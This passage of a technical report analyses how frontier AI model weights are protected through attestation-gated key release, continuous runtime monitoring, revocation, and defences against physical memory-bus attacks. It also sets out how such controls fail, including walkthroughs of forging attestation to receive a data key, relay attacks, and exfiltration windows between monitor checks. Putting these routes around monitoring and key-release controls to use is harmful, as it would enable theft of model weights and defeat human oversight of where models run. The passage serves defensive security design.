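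Putting evidence into the handshake is easy to get wrong. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden analysed attested TLS with ProVerif, a program that searches a model of a protocol for attacks. In his abstract for the Confidential Computing Summit, he reported vulnerabilities in the Consortium's Interoperable RA-TLS and in an IETF draft, `draft-fossati-tls-attestation`. According to Spina and colleagues, the Consortium's attestation group has formally proved that some designs that attest during the handshake allow relay attacks, while attestation after the handshake resists them. This work led to TB-6.

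A likely reason for the difference is that the two sides are still agreeing on the connection's secrets during the handshake, so evidence sent then can't cover them all. Evidence sent afterwards can include a value unique to that connection, but a program may start sending secrets before the check finishes. A key service can avoid this because it has only one secret to send and can wait.

Formal proofs also have limits. ProVerif assumes perfect cryptography and tests only the logic of the messages. It would not detect that a VM leaks its private key or that a programmer forgot to compare two hashes, so a product that uses a proven design still needs testing.

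Sardar also concluded that combining ordinary web certificates with attestation can be more secure than replacing one with the other. Attestation shows what a machine is running but not who owns it. Anyone who obtains a copy of the developer's VM image and buys a suitable server can produce genuine attestation evidence for that image. A key service should therefore check identity as well as attestation, using a certificate or a list of approved chips.

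### The release flow in NVIDIA's reference architecture

In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model provider places the keys and release policy in an on-premises key management system, and the platform operator launches the provider's signed VM image. After the usual nonce and evidence check, the key management system's key broker confirms the requester's identity and the verifier's result before sending the key into the VM.

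The verifier rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware or VM measurements, disabled security features, revoked certificates and GPUs in an unapproved state. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* adds that the system must "fail closed", so a missing reference value blocks release of the keys just as a wrong one does. The system must also log each attestation and release without recording keys, weights or customers' data.

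NVIDIA specifies that the key travels "over a secure channel" and that a nonce prevents replay, but a nonce alone doesn't prevent a relay. The developer should get written confirmation that the evidence includes the channel's public key. The location of the key management system matters too, because if the customer's own staff administer it, the people the developer distrusts also control the release of the key.

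An image with a built-in access route passes attestation like any other, and anyone who uses the route is inside the TEE with the weights. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* advises model providers to leave out unnecessary packages and disable interactive administrator access, but allows an emergency access route with separate approval. The developer should give an image with an emergency route its own measurement and withhold production keys from it.

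NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* gives an example of a working system, a server with two AMD processors and eight RTX Pro 6000 GPUs. The system allows outgoing connections only to the key broker, the image registry and NVIDIA's certificate data. These limits would slow a thief who broke into the VM, but a hostile platform operator could remove them because the operator manages the network. Rules inside the measured VM would be more reliable.

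The example lists four tests: the VM boots, attestation succeeds, the key broker releases a test key, and the model answers requests. These confirm that an approved system works, but they would also pass if the key broker released keys to everyone. The developer should therefore add tests in which the broker must refuse the key, such as one with old firmware and another with a GPU outside confidential mode.

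### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

The confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026 for developers whose customers insist on running models on their own infrastructure. The manifest attaches the release conditions to the model in a standard form, whereas NVIDIA's flow leaves the policy format to the parties. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), the manifest is a developer preview with a Python software kit and a public test suite.

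OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, explains the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. A manifest identifies the weights and lists both the approved measurements of the serving software and the platform evidence the server must supply. The model's builder and the custodian who runs the key-release service sign the manifest. An optional link to a separate model-signing standard connects the weights to their publisher.

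At release, the key broker issues a single-use challenge. The server returns evidence that covers the challenge, its software measurement and a temporary public key. If all checks pass, the broker encrypts the data key to that public key, so a relay receives only ciphertext. This matches the inner channel that Spina and colleagues suggest for networks with load balancers. The server must renew its permission regularly and erase its key if it doesn't.

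The broker has to know in advance which manifest to accept. Otherwise an attacker could invent a builder and a custodian and sign a permissive manifest with both keys, and the signatures would be valid. To prevent this, the broker stores the identity of the approved manifest and ignores any other, which Siddique calls pinning.

He also ran the public example, in which the broker released a placeholder key for an approved measurement and refused one for an unapproved measurement. The test suite has four levels with 32, 37, 12 and 10 checks, and all 91 passed. But the example and the suite use synthetic evidence, and the suite does not verify GPU signatures. They show that the program follows its own rules, which is useful for finding bugs, but they provide little evidence about real hardware.

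OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files, according to Help Net Security. That helps outsiders confirm that the software matches its source code, but OPAQUE wrote both the source and the tests. An implementation of the specification written from scratch by a second company would be better evidence.

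Siddique acknowledges other limits. An approved program with an export function can still export the weights. A Python program's record that it erased a key doesn't prove that the key left the memory. A valid signature doesn't show whether the hardware made it or an attacker used a key stolen from the hardware. OPAQUE refers readers to published research on physical attacks for this last problem.

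The custodian's role looks like the weakest part of the design. The two signatures prevent either party from changing the manifest alone, but the custodian runs the broker that enforces it. Unless hardware controls the data key, a dishonest custodian could ignore the manifest and release the key. A developer that wants to protect "the model from the customer", as Siddique puts it, should not let the customer be the custodian.

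### A sample release policy

The policy below is for a model that needs one confidential VM with eight GPUs. The minimum firmware and driver versions come from NVIDIA's example server. The other values are illustrative.

| Rule | Condition for releasing the key | Attack that the rule blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The request names one approved model version, which has its own data key | A server approved for a small model asks for the key to a larger one |
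| Processor | Genuine AMD chip with SEV-SNP, on the developer's list of chips | An attacker runs the approved image on a server they bought |
| Processor firmware | SNP firmware 1.55 or later | The host installs old firmware with a known flaw |
| Debugging | Off since boot on the processor and every GPU | The operator reads memory through a debugging feature |
| Code | Hashes of the start-up firmware, operating system and inference program match the approved values | An altered program copies the weights out |
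| GPU driver | Version 580 or later, inside the measured image | An image contains a driver with a known flaw |
| Accelerators | Exactly eight GPUs of the approved model, each with a different identity | The host adds a fake GPU, or one GPU answers for several |
| GPU mode | Confidential mode on, developer mode off | The host reads GPU memory or performance counters |
| Freshness | The key service's own nonce, used once and less than 60 seconds old | An attacker replays an old report |
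| Channel | The report includes a hash of the VM's temporary public key, and the key service encrypts the data key to that public key | An attacker relays another machine's report |
| Missing checks | Refuse if any check fails, does not run or has no reference value | An attacker blocks a check that would fail |
| Policy changes | Two people from different teams sign each change, and neither runs the servers | One bribed or hacked employee loosens a rule |

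Most of the other rules depend on the code rule, because without it an attacker's own program in a genuine confidential VM would satisfy all of them and receive the key. The channel rule also relies on it, because only approved software can be expected to put its own public key in the report. The developer has to list a hash that appears in the evidence. NVIDIA's example requires the operator to register the image's SHA-256 digest before the broker releases a production key, but the digest of a stored file is different from the measurement that the processor signs at launch.

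Several numbers depend on the hardware. The 1.55 minimum is for AMD's Genoa processors, so other generations need their own. NVIDIA's example server contains eight GPUs but appears to assign one to each VM. If so, the accelerator rule for that server should require exactly one GPU. The list of approved chips also needs an update whenever a technician replaces a processor, which gives an attacker a regular opportunity to add their own chip.

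### If an attacker controls the policy

If the policy had no rule about approvers, an attacker who took over one administrator's account could build a copy of the approved image, add a command that sends the decrypted weights to an outside address, and put the new image's hash on the approved list. When the attacker started this image on a genuine server, every check would pass, the key service would release the key, and the log would record an ordinary release. Withdrawing the key afterwards would not recover the weights.

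Requiring two people to approve the key-release policy works only if the system that holds the key enforces the requirement. If the key service reads its rules from a database, anyone who can edit the database can skip the approvals. The HSM or the key service should therefore verify both signatures on the policy before each release. The key service's software and settings need the same protection, and NVIDIA counts the key broker's configuration as part of the trust boundary.

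The second approver also needs a way to judge the change, because an approver who sees only the hash has to trust the person who submitted it. With a reproducible build, they can review the source code, build the image separately and confirm that the hashes match.

An attacker who controls the key service and its HSM credentials can ignore the policy. One defence is to split the data key between two services with different administrators. The developer chooses a random 256-bit value A and calculates B = K ⊕ A, where K is the data key and ⊕ compares two values bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. One service holds A and the other holds B. Each checks the evidence against its own copy of the policy before sending its part to the VM, which calculates K = A ⊕ B.

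Either part alone is a random number that reveals nothing about K, so the attacker has to take over both services. If the services use different verifiers, the split also guards against a bug in one of them. However, it lowers availability. If each service works 99.9 percent of the time and their failures are independent, both work 99.8 percent of the time, and servers can't start when either is down. The split adds little protection if the same two people approve changes for both services.

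A developer could also notify every approver of each new hash and wait a day before it takes effect, so that someone might spot a change they didn't expect. Urgent security fixes would need a faster route, which should require more approvers than an ordinary change because an attacker would try to use it.

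## Keeping trust current after start-up

A server may run the model for months after it passes attestation and receives the key. NVIDIA describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event", which keeps it from slowing individual requests. NVIDIA also recommended "regular attestation" when it released confidential mode for the H100 in 2024.

### What a start-up check misses

An approved server can become unsafe in several ways after it has the key:

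- **New code.** Inference software written in Python can load or generate code while it runs. An attacker who exploits a bug in it can run a program that the measured image never contained.
- **A changed kernel.** The launch measurement covers the operating-system kernel as the server loaded it. A rootkit can change the running copy in memory, and the original hash stays the same.
- **Newly discovered flaws.** Researchers may find a vulnerability in firmware that was up to date when the server started. Nothing on the server has changed, but its old attestation result is no longer a reason to trust it.

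A developer that stores each server's firmware versions can search those records to find vulnerable servers, but it needs fresh evidence from inside the VM to detect new code or a changed kernel.

### MITRE's draft framework

Spina and colleagues' *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* attempts to standardise that evidence. MITRE released version 0.9.6 for public review on 16 July, with comments due by 31 August, and the working group plans to revise the draft in response (MITRE, 2026). TRACE, a separate specification for runtime evidence from AI agents, went to the Linux Foundation in August (Kovacs, 2026, *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation*).

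Six of the framework's twelve authors work at MITRE. Four work at Fr0ntierX, which develops a confidential-computing platform, and two at Invary, which develops software that checks kernels for tampering. Both companies could gain customers if buyers adopt the framework.

Spina and colleagues divide the evidence into three layers:

| Layer | What it covers | When the server collects it | Possible verdicts |
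|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Platform | Genuine hardware, firmware versions, debug status, GPUs | Mainly at start-up | PASS or FAIL |
| 2. Image | Kernel, containers, programs and model files | At start-up and when containers start or change | PASS or FAIL |
| 3. Runtime | Kernel memory, new programs, network connections | Every 60 seconds by default | PASS, ALERT or FAIL |

For the runtime layer, the software hashes the tables that the kernel uses to handle requests from programs and interrupts from hardware. It also compares the loaded kernel modules, new programs and outgoing connections with approved lists. These lists should be fairly easy to write for an inference server, which runs a few programs and contacts a few addresses, but much harder to maintain on a research cluster where staff start new programs all day.

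Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026) also argue for layered attestation in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, because an adversary could manipulate attestations that cover only a few components. Three of them helped write the MITRE framework, so their paper is not independent support for it.

### The split verifier and its verdicts

Spina and colleagues place a verifier inside or beside the TEE. They call it a split verifier because one part collects evidence and the other, the appraiser, checks it. A publisher then sends the signed verdict to the developer's systems, which can revoke access to keys or block traffic.

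An attacker who controls the VM's kernel could tamper with an appraiser that depends on it. The draft allows the appraiser to run either in a container beside the workload or at a higher hardware privilege level. A developer protecting frontier weights should require the higher privilege level, where the VM's kernel can't modify the appraiser.

The publisher might also send false verdicts or stop sending them. Each message therefore has a signature and a number that increases with each message, and the developer's system stops trusting a server whose messages stop. Spina and colleagues also want verdicts in a public log that nobody can edit, so that others can catch a publisher that issues conflicting verdicts. A private log that an outside auditor can read may be safer for a frontier developer, because attackers might use a public log to find servers that are failing checks.

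A FAIL in any active layer revokes trust in the whole server. An ALERT without a FAIL notifies the developer but leaves the server running. ALERT lets operators study normal behaviour before they enforce the rules, but they could leave the behaviour checks in this learning mode indefinitely.

The draft also defines three profiles. "Hardware" includes only the first layer, "Workload" the first two, and "Full" all three. A buyer that wants runtime checks should therefore ask for the Full profile with enforcement switched on.

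### How much can leave in 60 seconds

If checks run every 60 seconds, an attacker has up to a minute between them, which is enough to send 75 GB over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. That is less than 4 percent of a 2 TB model. Spina and colleagues recommend revoking trust after two intervals with no message from the publisher. An attacker who stops the publisher's messages would then have 120 seconds to send 150 GB, which could be all of a smaller model.

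The data key is a bigger problem because it fits in one network packet, and a thief may already have the encrypted weights. The VM should erase the key as soon as it has loaded the weights and block outgoing connections it doesn't need. Blocking works immediately, while a periodic check would find the problem only after it happened.

Spina and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in the runtime checks:

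- An attacker can redirect kernel functions through Linux's own tracing features without changing the tables that the software hashes. The draft asks suppliers to list active tracing hooks or disclose that they don't.
- An attacker who stays within the workload's normal behaviour won't trigger an alarm. This includes hiding data in permitted traffic, and an inference server has to send answers to its users.
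- Some attacks change only a program's data, such as a flag that marks a user as an administrator, and run no new code.
- GPU makers have no standard way to report how programs use GPU memory, so the monitoring mostly covers the processor side.

The framework also lacks experimental support. MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026) states that the working group has not formally tested the framework against the threat catalogues it drew on, and lists tests on a reference implementation as future work. The annex assumes that the attacker can't physically tamper with the hardware or steal its signing keys.

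### The load on a large fleet

Suppose a developer has 100,000 accelerators in servers of eight and wants a new report from each accelerator every 60 seconds:

- **Accelerators:** 100,000 ÷ 60 = 1,667 checks per second.
- **With processors:** 12,500 servers add 12,500 reports, so the total is 112,500 ÷ 60 = 1,875 checks per second.
- **With local appraisal:** if each server checks its own evidence and sends one verdict, the central system receives 12,500 ÷ 60 = 208 messages per second.

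Local appraisal moves the work to the servers without removing it. *RPASCA*, an IETF draft from April 2026, also proposes local appraisal for continuous monitoring in large data centres.

The developer may not need a GPU report every minute. The 60-second default applies to runtime evidence, while firmware and GPU settings rarely change without a restart. Checking each GPU once an hour would take only 28 checks per second. Spina and colleagues let each deployment choose how often to check but want the system to support immediate checks on request, for example after a warning about a new attack.

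The system also needs spare capacity for restarts. If a power cut restarts the whole fleet, all 100,000 GPUs need checking at once, and a verifier built for 1,667 checks per second would take a minute to clear the queue even without retries.

### When the verifier is unreachable

If a server requests the key while the verifier is down, the key service should refuse, as it does whenever a check is missing. Refusing only delays the server's start.

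Servers that already hold the weights are a harder case. At the default interval, two minutes without messages would make every affected server untrusted, so a network fault could shut down the whole service. A hostile host could do the same by dropping packets, and MITRE concedes that confidential computing can't prevent such an attack.

One remedy is to have a second way to verify attestation evidence. For example, if a cloud provider's verification service fails, the developer could check the hardware's reports directly against the chip maker's certificates.

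A developer can also allow a grace period, during which running servers keep working but can't receive new keys. Its length should depend on how fast data can leave the servers. In 30 minutes, an attacker could send 2.25 TB over a 10-gigabit link, enough to copy a 2 TB model. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second, the attacker could send only 22.5 GB in that time. Equipment that the attacker doesn't control has to enforce the limit.

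The developer should decide this before an outage, when nobody is under pressure to switch the checks off. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* includes key-service outages and expired attestation data in the runbook, the written instructions operators follow when something fails.

### False alarms during training

A false alarm on an inference server usually causes little disruption because other servers can take over its requests. In a large training run, the GPUs work in step, so losing one server can stop all of them. The run then has to resume from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress.

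Suppose a run uses 10,000 GPUs, each GPU is checked every minute, and one check in a million fails by mistake. That makes 14.4 million checks a day, so the run would stop about 14 times a day. If each stop loses half an hour of work and restarting takes another half hour, the run would lose more than half of each day. These figures are invented, but they show how an error rate that is harmless at start-up can waste much of a run when checks repeat every minute.

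Retrying attestation clears random faults but not software bugs. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists a known issue in which GPU attestation may fail on the measurement at index 9, and says that Google and NVIDIA are working on a fix. Retrying might produce the same mismatch each time. Ignoring measurement 9 would hide real tampering with whatever it covers, so it would be safer to accept only the specific wrong value that the vendor has confirmed is harmless, and to set an end date for the exception.

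Operators can also stop a VM by accident. NVIDIA's driver uses a "ready-state" to record whether the system has passed attestation. NVIDIA warns that if someone sets it to 0 afterwards, the driver fails to load and the only remedy is to reset the whole VM.

For training, the developer could respond in stages, first cutting a suspicious server's outside connections and then replacing it with a spare that starts from the last checkpoint saved before the alarm. The developer should still stop a server at once if a kernel or firmware failure is confirmed, since the server holds part of the weights. Spina and colleagues suggest automated recovery, with human oversight that depends on the severity of the failure. They leave attestation for training runs across many servers to future work.

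### Firmware updates and minimum versions

Chip makers raise the security version number with each security fix, and the verifier's policy sets the lowest number it accepts. Spina and colleagues call that minimum `min_tcb_version` and apply it to the boot loader, the TEE firmware and the processor's microcode.

AMD and Intel attestation systems handle versions differently. An AMD chip derives its signing key partly from its firmware version, so old firmware can't sign a report as if it were newer. Intel publishes signed lists that rate each platform version, and a verifier can refuse versions marked out of date. In both cases the verifier's policy determines which versions are accepted, so a published fix doesn't protect the weights until the developer raises the minimum version its verifier accepts.

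The minimum version also stops rollback, in which a host restarts a server with old firmware to bring back a known flaw. Spina and colleagues treat every restart as a new session with no inherited trust, so the old version number would appear in the new report. Some chips also block firmware that the maker has revoked, which stops the rollback earlier.

The minimum version a feature needs to work can differ from the minimum version needed for security. For Hopper's eight-GPU mode, NVIDIA lists firmware bundle 1.8.0 and verifier 1.5.0 as the minimums, but a version that meets them could still have a security flaw discovered later.

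Every firmware update also changes reference values, so the verifier has to accept both the old and new versions while servers are being updated. If the developer raises the minimum accepted version before updating the servers, healthy machines lose access to the key. If it never raises the minimum, an attacker can keep using the old version. A developer that updates 500 servers a day would need 25 days for 12,500 servers, so it might update the most exposed machines first.

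### NVIDIA's change-control procedure

*Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* in NVIDIA's guide for virtual machines lists what an operator should do for each kind of change. NVIDIA last updated the guide on 1 June 2026.

| Change | What it affects | What NVIDIA requires |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware, host kernel, hypervisor or driver | Evidence, vendor support or the GPU's confidential mode | Check the support matrix and update reference values before releasing production keys |
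| VM image, bootloader or attestation software | Measurements of the VM | Record new measurements, approve the policy change and keep the old values for rollback |
| Model file or its key | File hash, key identifier or release policy | Register the new details and retire old keys |
| Verifier, key broker or HSM | Checks or key release | Test that good systems pass and bad ones fail, and check the logs |
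| Emergency shutdown of key release | Approved or suspect workloads | Name who has the authority, log the action and have a recovery procedure |

Suppose NVIDIA fixes a flaw in the GPU driver, and the developer includes that driver in its VM image. The update falls under the first two rows of the table. The developer could proceed as follows:

1. Confirm that NVIDIA supports the new driver with the server's processor, GPU model and firmware.
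2. Build the new image, start it on a test server and record its measurements. The test server should receive only a test key.
3. Have two people approve the new measurements, ideally after each has built the image independently.
4. Test that the new image receives the test key and that an altered image doesn't. NVIDIA requires such tests only for changes to the verifier and key system, but they would also catch mistakes in the new policy.
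5. Update the servers in batches while the key service accepts both images.
6. Remove the old image from the approved list and raise the minimum driver version.
7. Restart any server that still runs the old image.

NVIDIA's advice to keep rollback values needs care when the update fixes a security flaw. If the old measurements stay on the approved list, an attacker can start the old image and receive the key. The developer should archive the old measurements and require the usual approvals before using them again.

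In its Kubernetes version of the table, NVIDIA asks operators to record who shut down key release, why, what the shutdown affected and how they will approve recovery. These records matter because an insider could use the emergency shutdown for sabotage, or restore key release before anyone has fixed the problem.

### What revocation can take back

A developer or chip maker can withdraw permission at several points, but each withdrawal mainly affects future requests:

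| What someone withdraws | What it stops | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of an image or firmware version | Key release to servers that use it | Servers that already have the key |
| A chip's certificate | Acceptance of its future reports | Keys that the chip's VM received earlier |
| A server's identity credential | Its access to other services | Weights in its memory |
| The model's data key in the HSM | All further release of that key | Copies in running VMs or in a thief's hands |

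The verifier has to check for revoked certificates. NVIDIA runs an online service for this, separate from its service for reference values. If the verifier gets no response, it should treat the check as failed, as it should with other checks.

Identity credentials are easier to withdraw than the data key because they can expire quickly. Spina and colleagues recommend a maximum lifetime of two to three attestation intervals, which is two to three minutes at the default interval. The data key has no such expiry and will decrypt the same file for as long as the file exists.

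The key service applies its policy when it releases the key. After that, the key is in the VM's encrypted memory, and the isolation that keeps the operator out also prevents the key service from deleting it. Changing the policy therefore has no effect on a key the VM already holds.

An inference server can keep running after its keys are revoked following a FAIL. It needs the data key only while it loads the model, and can then answer requests from the weights in GPU memory until someone stops it. Spina and colleagues write that the workload "effectively becomes inert" once keys are revoked, which may be true of a program that needs the key service each time it decrypts something.

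To remove the weights from a running server, the developer has to shut down the VM and reset its GPUs, which wipes their memory. The developer can do this in its own data centre, but it depends on the provider in a rented one, and a customer can refuse on its own premises. Software in the VM can help by erasing the key and weights unless the key service regularly renews the VM's permission, as OPAQUE's manifest requires. The VM then needs a clock that the host can't slow down, or the customer could make each permission last longer. An attacker who controls the VM's software can also skip the erasure.

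If a data key may have leaked, the developer can encrypt the weights again with a new key, but the old key still decrypts every copy of the old file. Because the encrypted file sits in ordinary storage, a thief may have copied it long before obtaining the key. Unless the developer can show that nobody copied the file, it has to treat that version of the model as stolen.

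## Accounting for physical attacks and stolen attestation keys

A key service trusts attestation evidence because only a genuine, intact chip should be able to sign it. Since 2024, researchers have violated that assumption on Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing at most $1,000.

### Four attacks on server memory

A server's main memory sits in plug-in modules outside the processor chip. The processor encrypts what a confidential VM stores there, but in current server products the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an attacker who can observe the memory traffic can learn from the repetitions. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) calls this a step back from Intel's older SGX design for desktop chips, which Intel replaced to raise the protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

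| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | Products affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, 2024 | One visit to a memory module | About $10 | AMD SEV-SNP | A way to defeat SEV-SNP attestation |
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Limited access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, with DDR4 memory | Data from protected memory; on SGX, also the ability to change it |
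| WireTap, 2025 | Direct access to the hardware | Up to $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | SGX attestation keys |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Direct access to the hardware and control of the host's operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 processors, with DDR5 memory | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD confidential VM |

The BadRAM figures come from De Meulemeester and Wilke's slides, *BadRAM* (2025). The cost of Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on both attacks. *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025), a post by the test equipment maker Keysight, puts the cost of Battering RAM and WireTap between $50 and $1,000.

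AMD released firmware against BadRAM, and SecurityWeek reports that the researchers confirmed the fix. The same team then built Battering RAM, which defeats those firmware defences, according to TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the abstract of a talk on both attacks. KU Leuven says the remaining weakness is in the hardware architecture and that the attack leaves no trace. It considers data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance programmes realistic attackers.

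The hardware part of TEE.fail takes three minutes according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), or about 15 according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. Either would fit into a routine maintenance visit. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system, which a server's administrator already has. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Their own price excludes the expert labour behind the first attack, but later attackers can build on published research.

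In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) obtained a similar result using only control of the host's software. They extracted the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, derive their attestation keys. Anyone with this secret can forge a valid report for any firmware version. A minimum firmware version in the release policy therefore gives no protection on Milan, and a developer should refuse to release frontier weights to those processors.

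### Why a stolen key is worse than a leaked page

A 2 TB model fills about 488 million memory pages, so a thief who leaks them one at a time needs a long time on a machine that holds the weights. A thief with a stolen attestation key can work on any machine.

Each Intel server has a long-lived key that Intel certifies, and the server uses it to certify the keys that sign individual reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted the long-lived key from a machine that Intel's attestation rated "UpToDate", its best status. They could then certify their own signing keys and produce reports for software running outside a TEE. According to the forum post, one forged TDX report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at the highest trust level.

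Against a release policy like the one for eight GPUs described earlier, a forger with such a key could answer almost every rule:

- **Code, firmware and debugging.** The forger copies the approved measurements into the report, along with a current firmware version and debugging switched off.
- **Freshness.** The forger signs the key service's new nonce, as a real server would.
- **Channel.** The report contains a hash of the forger's own public key, so the key service encrypts the data key to the forger.

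The forger receives a 32-byte key that decrypts the whole model, and needs only a copy of the encrypted file from ordinary storage. The key service's log shows a normal release. Repeated attestation doesn't help, because the forger can sign a clean report every 60 seconds indefinitely. The verifier can't detect the forgery, because the signature is mathematically valid and the certificates lead back to Intel.

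A key service can still limit the use of stolen attestation keys by accepting only listed chips. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, points out that the chip maker's certificate ties a stolen key to the chip it came from. The service would therefore reject a key taken from a server that the thief bought, and the thief would need physical access to a listed machine. But one short visit to a listed machine would be enough to let the thief forge its evidence from anywhere until someone revokes its certificate, and nobody would have a reason to revoke it if the attack left no trace.

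Secrets other than attestation keys are also worth stealing. Chuang and colleagues attacked Secret Network, a blockchain system in which every participating server holds the same master key inside an SGX enclave. They extracted that key through a single server, without using the server's attestation keys. An inference fleet is similar if all its servers receive the same data key. Even with separate keys, each server or group of servers must hold a whole model.

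On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the team extracted signing keys from a standard cryptography program inside a confidential VM. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk overstates this result by describing it as the theft of AMD attestation keys. AMD makes its attestation signatures in a separate processor on the chip, while Intel makes them in an SGX enclave whose memory passes through the modules the researchers observed. The AMD result still matters for key release because a thief with the private key of a VM's connection can pose as that VM without forging anything.

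### What happened to NVIDIA's evidence

Chuang and colleagues passed attestation while running GPU workloads without any TEE protection. They did this without breaking a GPU or stealing an NVIDIA key, by presenting a valid NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, alongside forged TDX evidence. They demonstrated the attack on a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a chat interface for a language model, both of which used dstack, Phala's software kit for TDX.

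The usual defence can't stop this live relay. The developer trusts the VM to check that the GPU at the other end of the link is the one that signed the report, because the processor measured the VM's software. When the attacker forges that measurement, the VM may never run the check. The GPU's nonce still matches because the attacker can pass the real nonce to the distant GPU.

Asad and Grunseid write that the GPU releases its session keys only after both the processor's and the GPU's evidence have been validated. TEE.fail shows that both checks can pass with no protected VM at the other end. This demonstrates a practical weakness in NVIDIA's dependence on a TDX or SEV processor, which the SL5 Task Force criticised on design grounds.

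A key-release design based on the accelerator-only arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe would limit the damage. If the key service encrypted the data key to a public key included in the GPU's signed report, and the matching private key existed only inside the GPU, forged processor evidence would not help the attacker, who would have to break the GPU instead. Until a vendor supports this, a developer can at least list the identities of its GPUs beside those of its processors and record which GPUs belong in which server.

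### The vendors' reply and where it holds

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by stating that both attacks fall outside the scope of its memory encryption's protection. It says it published that limit in 2021, and that the encryption provides no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical access. It therefore planned no entry in the public CVE list of vulnerabilities. Intel (2025) kept the same position after TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

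The companies don't apply the rule to every case. AMD fixed BadRAM, and Intel recommends a cryptographic integrity mode, available on 5th-generation Xeon and on Xeon 6 processors with P-cores, as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. That mode is aimed at attackers who tamper with memory, and Intel doesn't claim that it stops those who only read the traffic, as in WireTap and TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them that a microcode update can't change the encryption engine in existing processors.

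The reply is reasonable for a cloud customer whose main worry is a remote hacker or a curious administrator. Nobody can carry out these attacks over a network, and the provider's guards and cameras protect against attempts made in person.

RAND's SL4 requires a TEE with protection against physical attacks. Intel and AMD both disclaim that protection, so their processors can't meet the requirement alone. A developer aiming for SL4 has to provide the physical security itself and shouldn't count the processor's TEE as an independent barrier against someone who gets past that security.

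These attacks may also be a problem lower on RAND's scale. The equipment for all four fits the $1,000 budget of OC1, the weakest category, although an OC1 attacker would lack the skill and access. An OC3 group has the skill and could gain access by bribing a technician. A developer that adds a TEE at SL3 to guard against cloud technicians is therefore relying on protection that the chip's maker does not claim to provide.

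On a customer's premises, the exclusion covers the most likely thief, the customer. HD Moore, chief executive of the security company runZero, says in Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) that the exclusion may not be obvious for on-premise deployments. The same article reports that chip makers and many TEE users focus on servers at the edge of networks, often in remote places where physical access is a top threat.

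### What independent studies of accelerators could not inspect

There is less outside evidence about the GPU than about the processor. Gu and colleagues had to infer much of how the H100 works. Asad and Grunseid measured Blackwell's speed but relied on the vendors' account of its protections. Chuang and colleagues bypassed the GPU. None of these teams opened a GPU package to reach the memory that holds the decrypted weights, so it is still an informed guess that doing so would destroy the chip.

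Research that builds on these products tends to inherit their assumptions. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting properties of large generative models, combines TDX with an H100. Its threat model treats the GPU's hardware as trusted and excludes memory-bus attacks and physical GPU swapping. An attestation scheme that is sound under those assumptions can still accept the forged evidence from TEE.fail.

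Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) note in *TDXRay* that most deployments also leave side channels out of the threat model, which shifts the burden to application developers who lack practical tools for measuring leaks. Unmitigated Risk reports that their attack on the processor reconstructed users' prompts word for word from encrypted TDX machines by watching how the tokenizer used the cache.

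Weights should be harder to recover in this way, because an ordinary layer reads all its weights in the same order whatever their values. But HyperTheft, a 2024 attack listed on the same blog, extracted model weights by observing ciphertext. In NVIDIA's usual arrangement, the weights pass through the processor's TEE on their way to the GPU, so a leak on the processor's side can expose them even if the GPU is secure.

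### Guarded buildings and proof of ownership

None of the four memory attacks is possible if no outsider can reach the server. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* goes furthest in restricting access. Its facilities follow parts of ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold classified information. Vestibules stop one person from following another inside, shielded racks contain radio emissions, and nobody works alone in the protected area. The draft also calls for accelerators that resist tampering, and notes that commercial threat models exclude such attacks.

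An attacker can extract an attestation key from a server elsewhere and use it to forge attestations, so guarding the developer's building is not enough. The developer also needs a way to tell its own chips from all others. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that the hardware is in a known data centre or, more restrictively, accepting only individually listed processors. Several blockchain projects have begun to do both.

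A developer that owns its servers can keep such a list itself. One that rents needs someone to vouch for the machines, and Sakurai compares several schemes:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Hardware covered | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK, a signing key for cloud providers | A cloud provider registered with AMD | SEV-SNP | Apparently closed to other organisations |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | SGX and TDX | Depends on identifiers specific to Intel |
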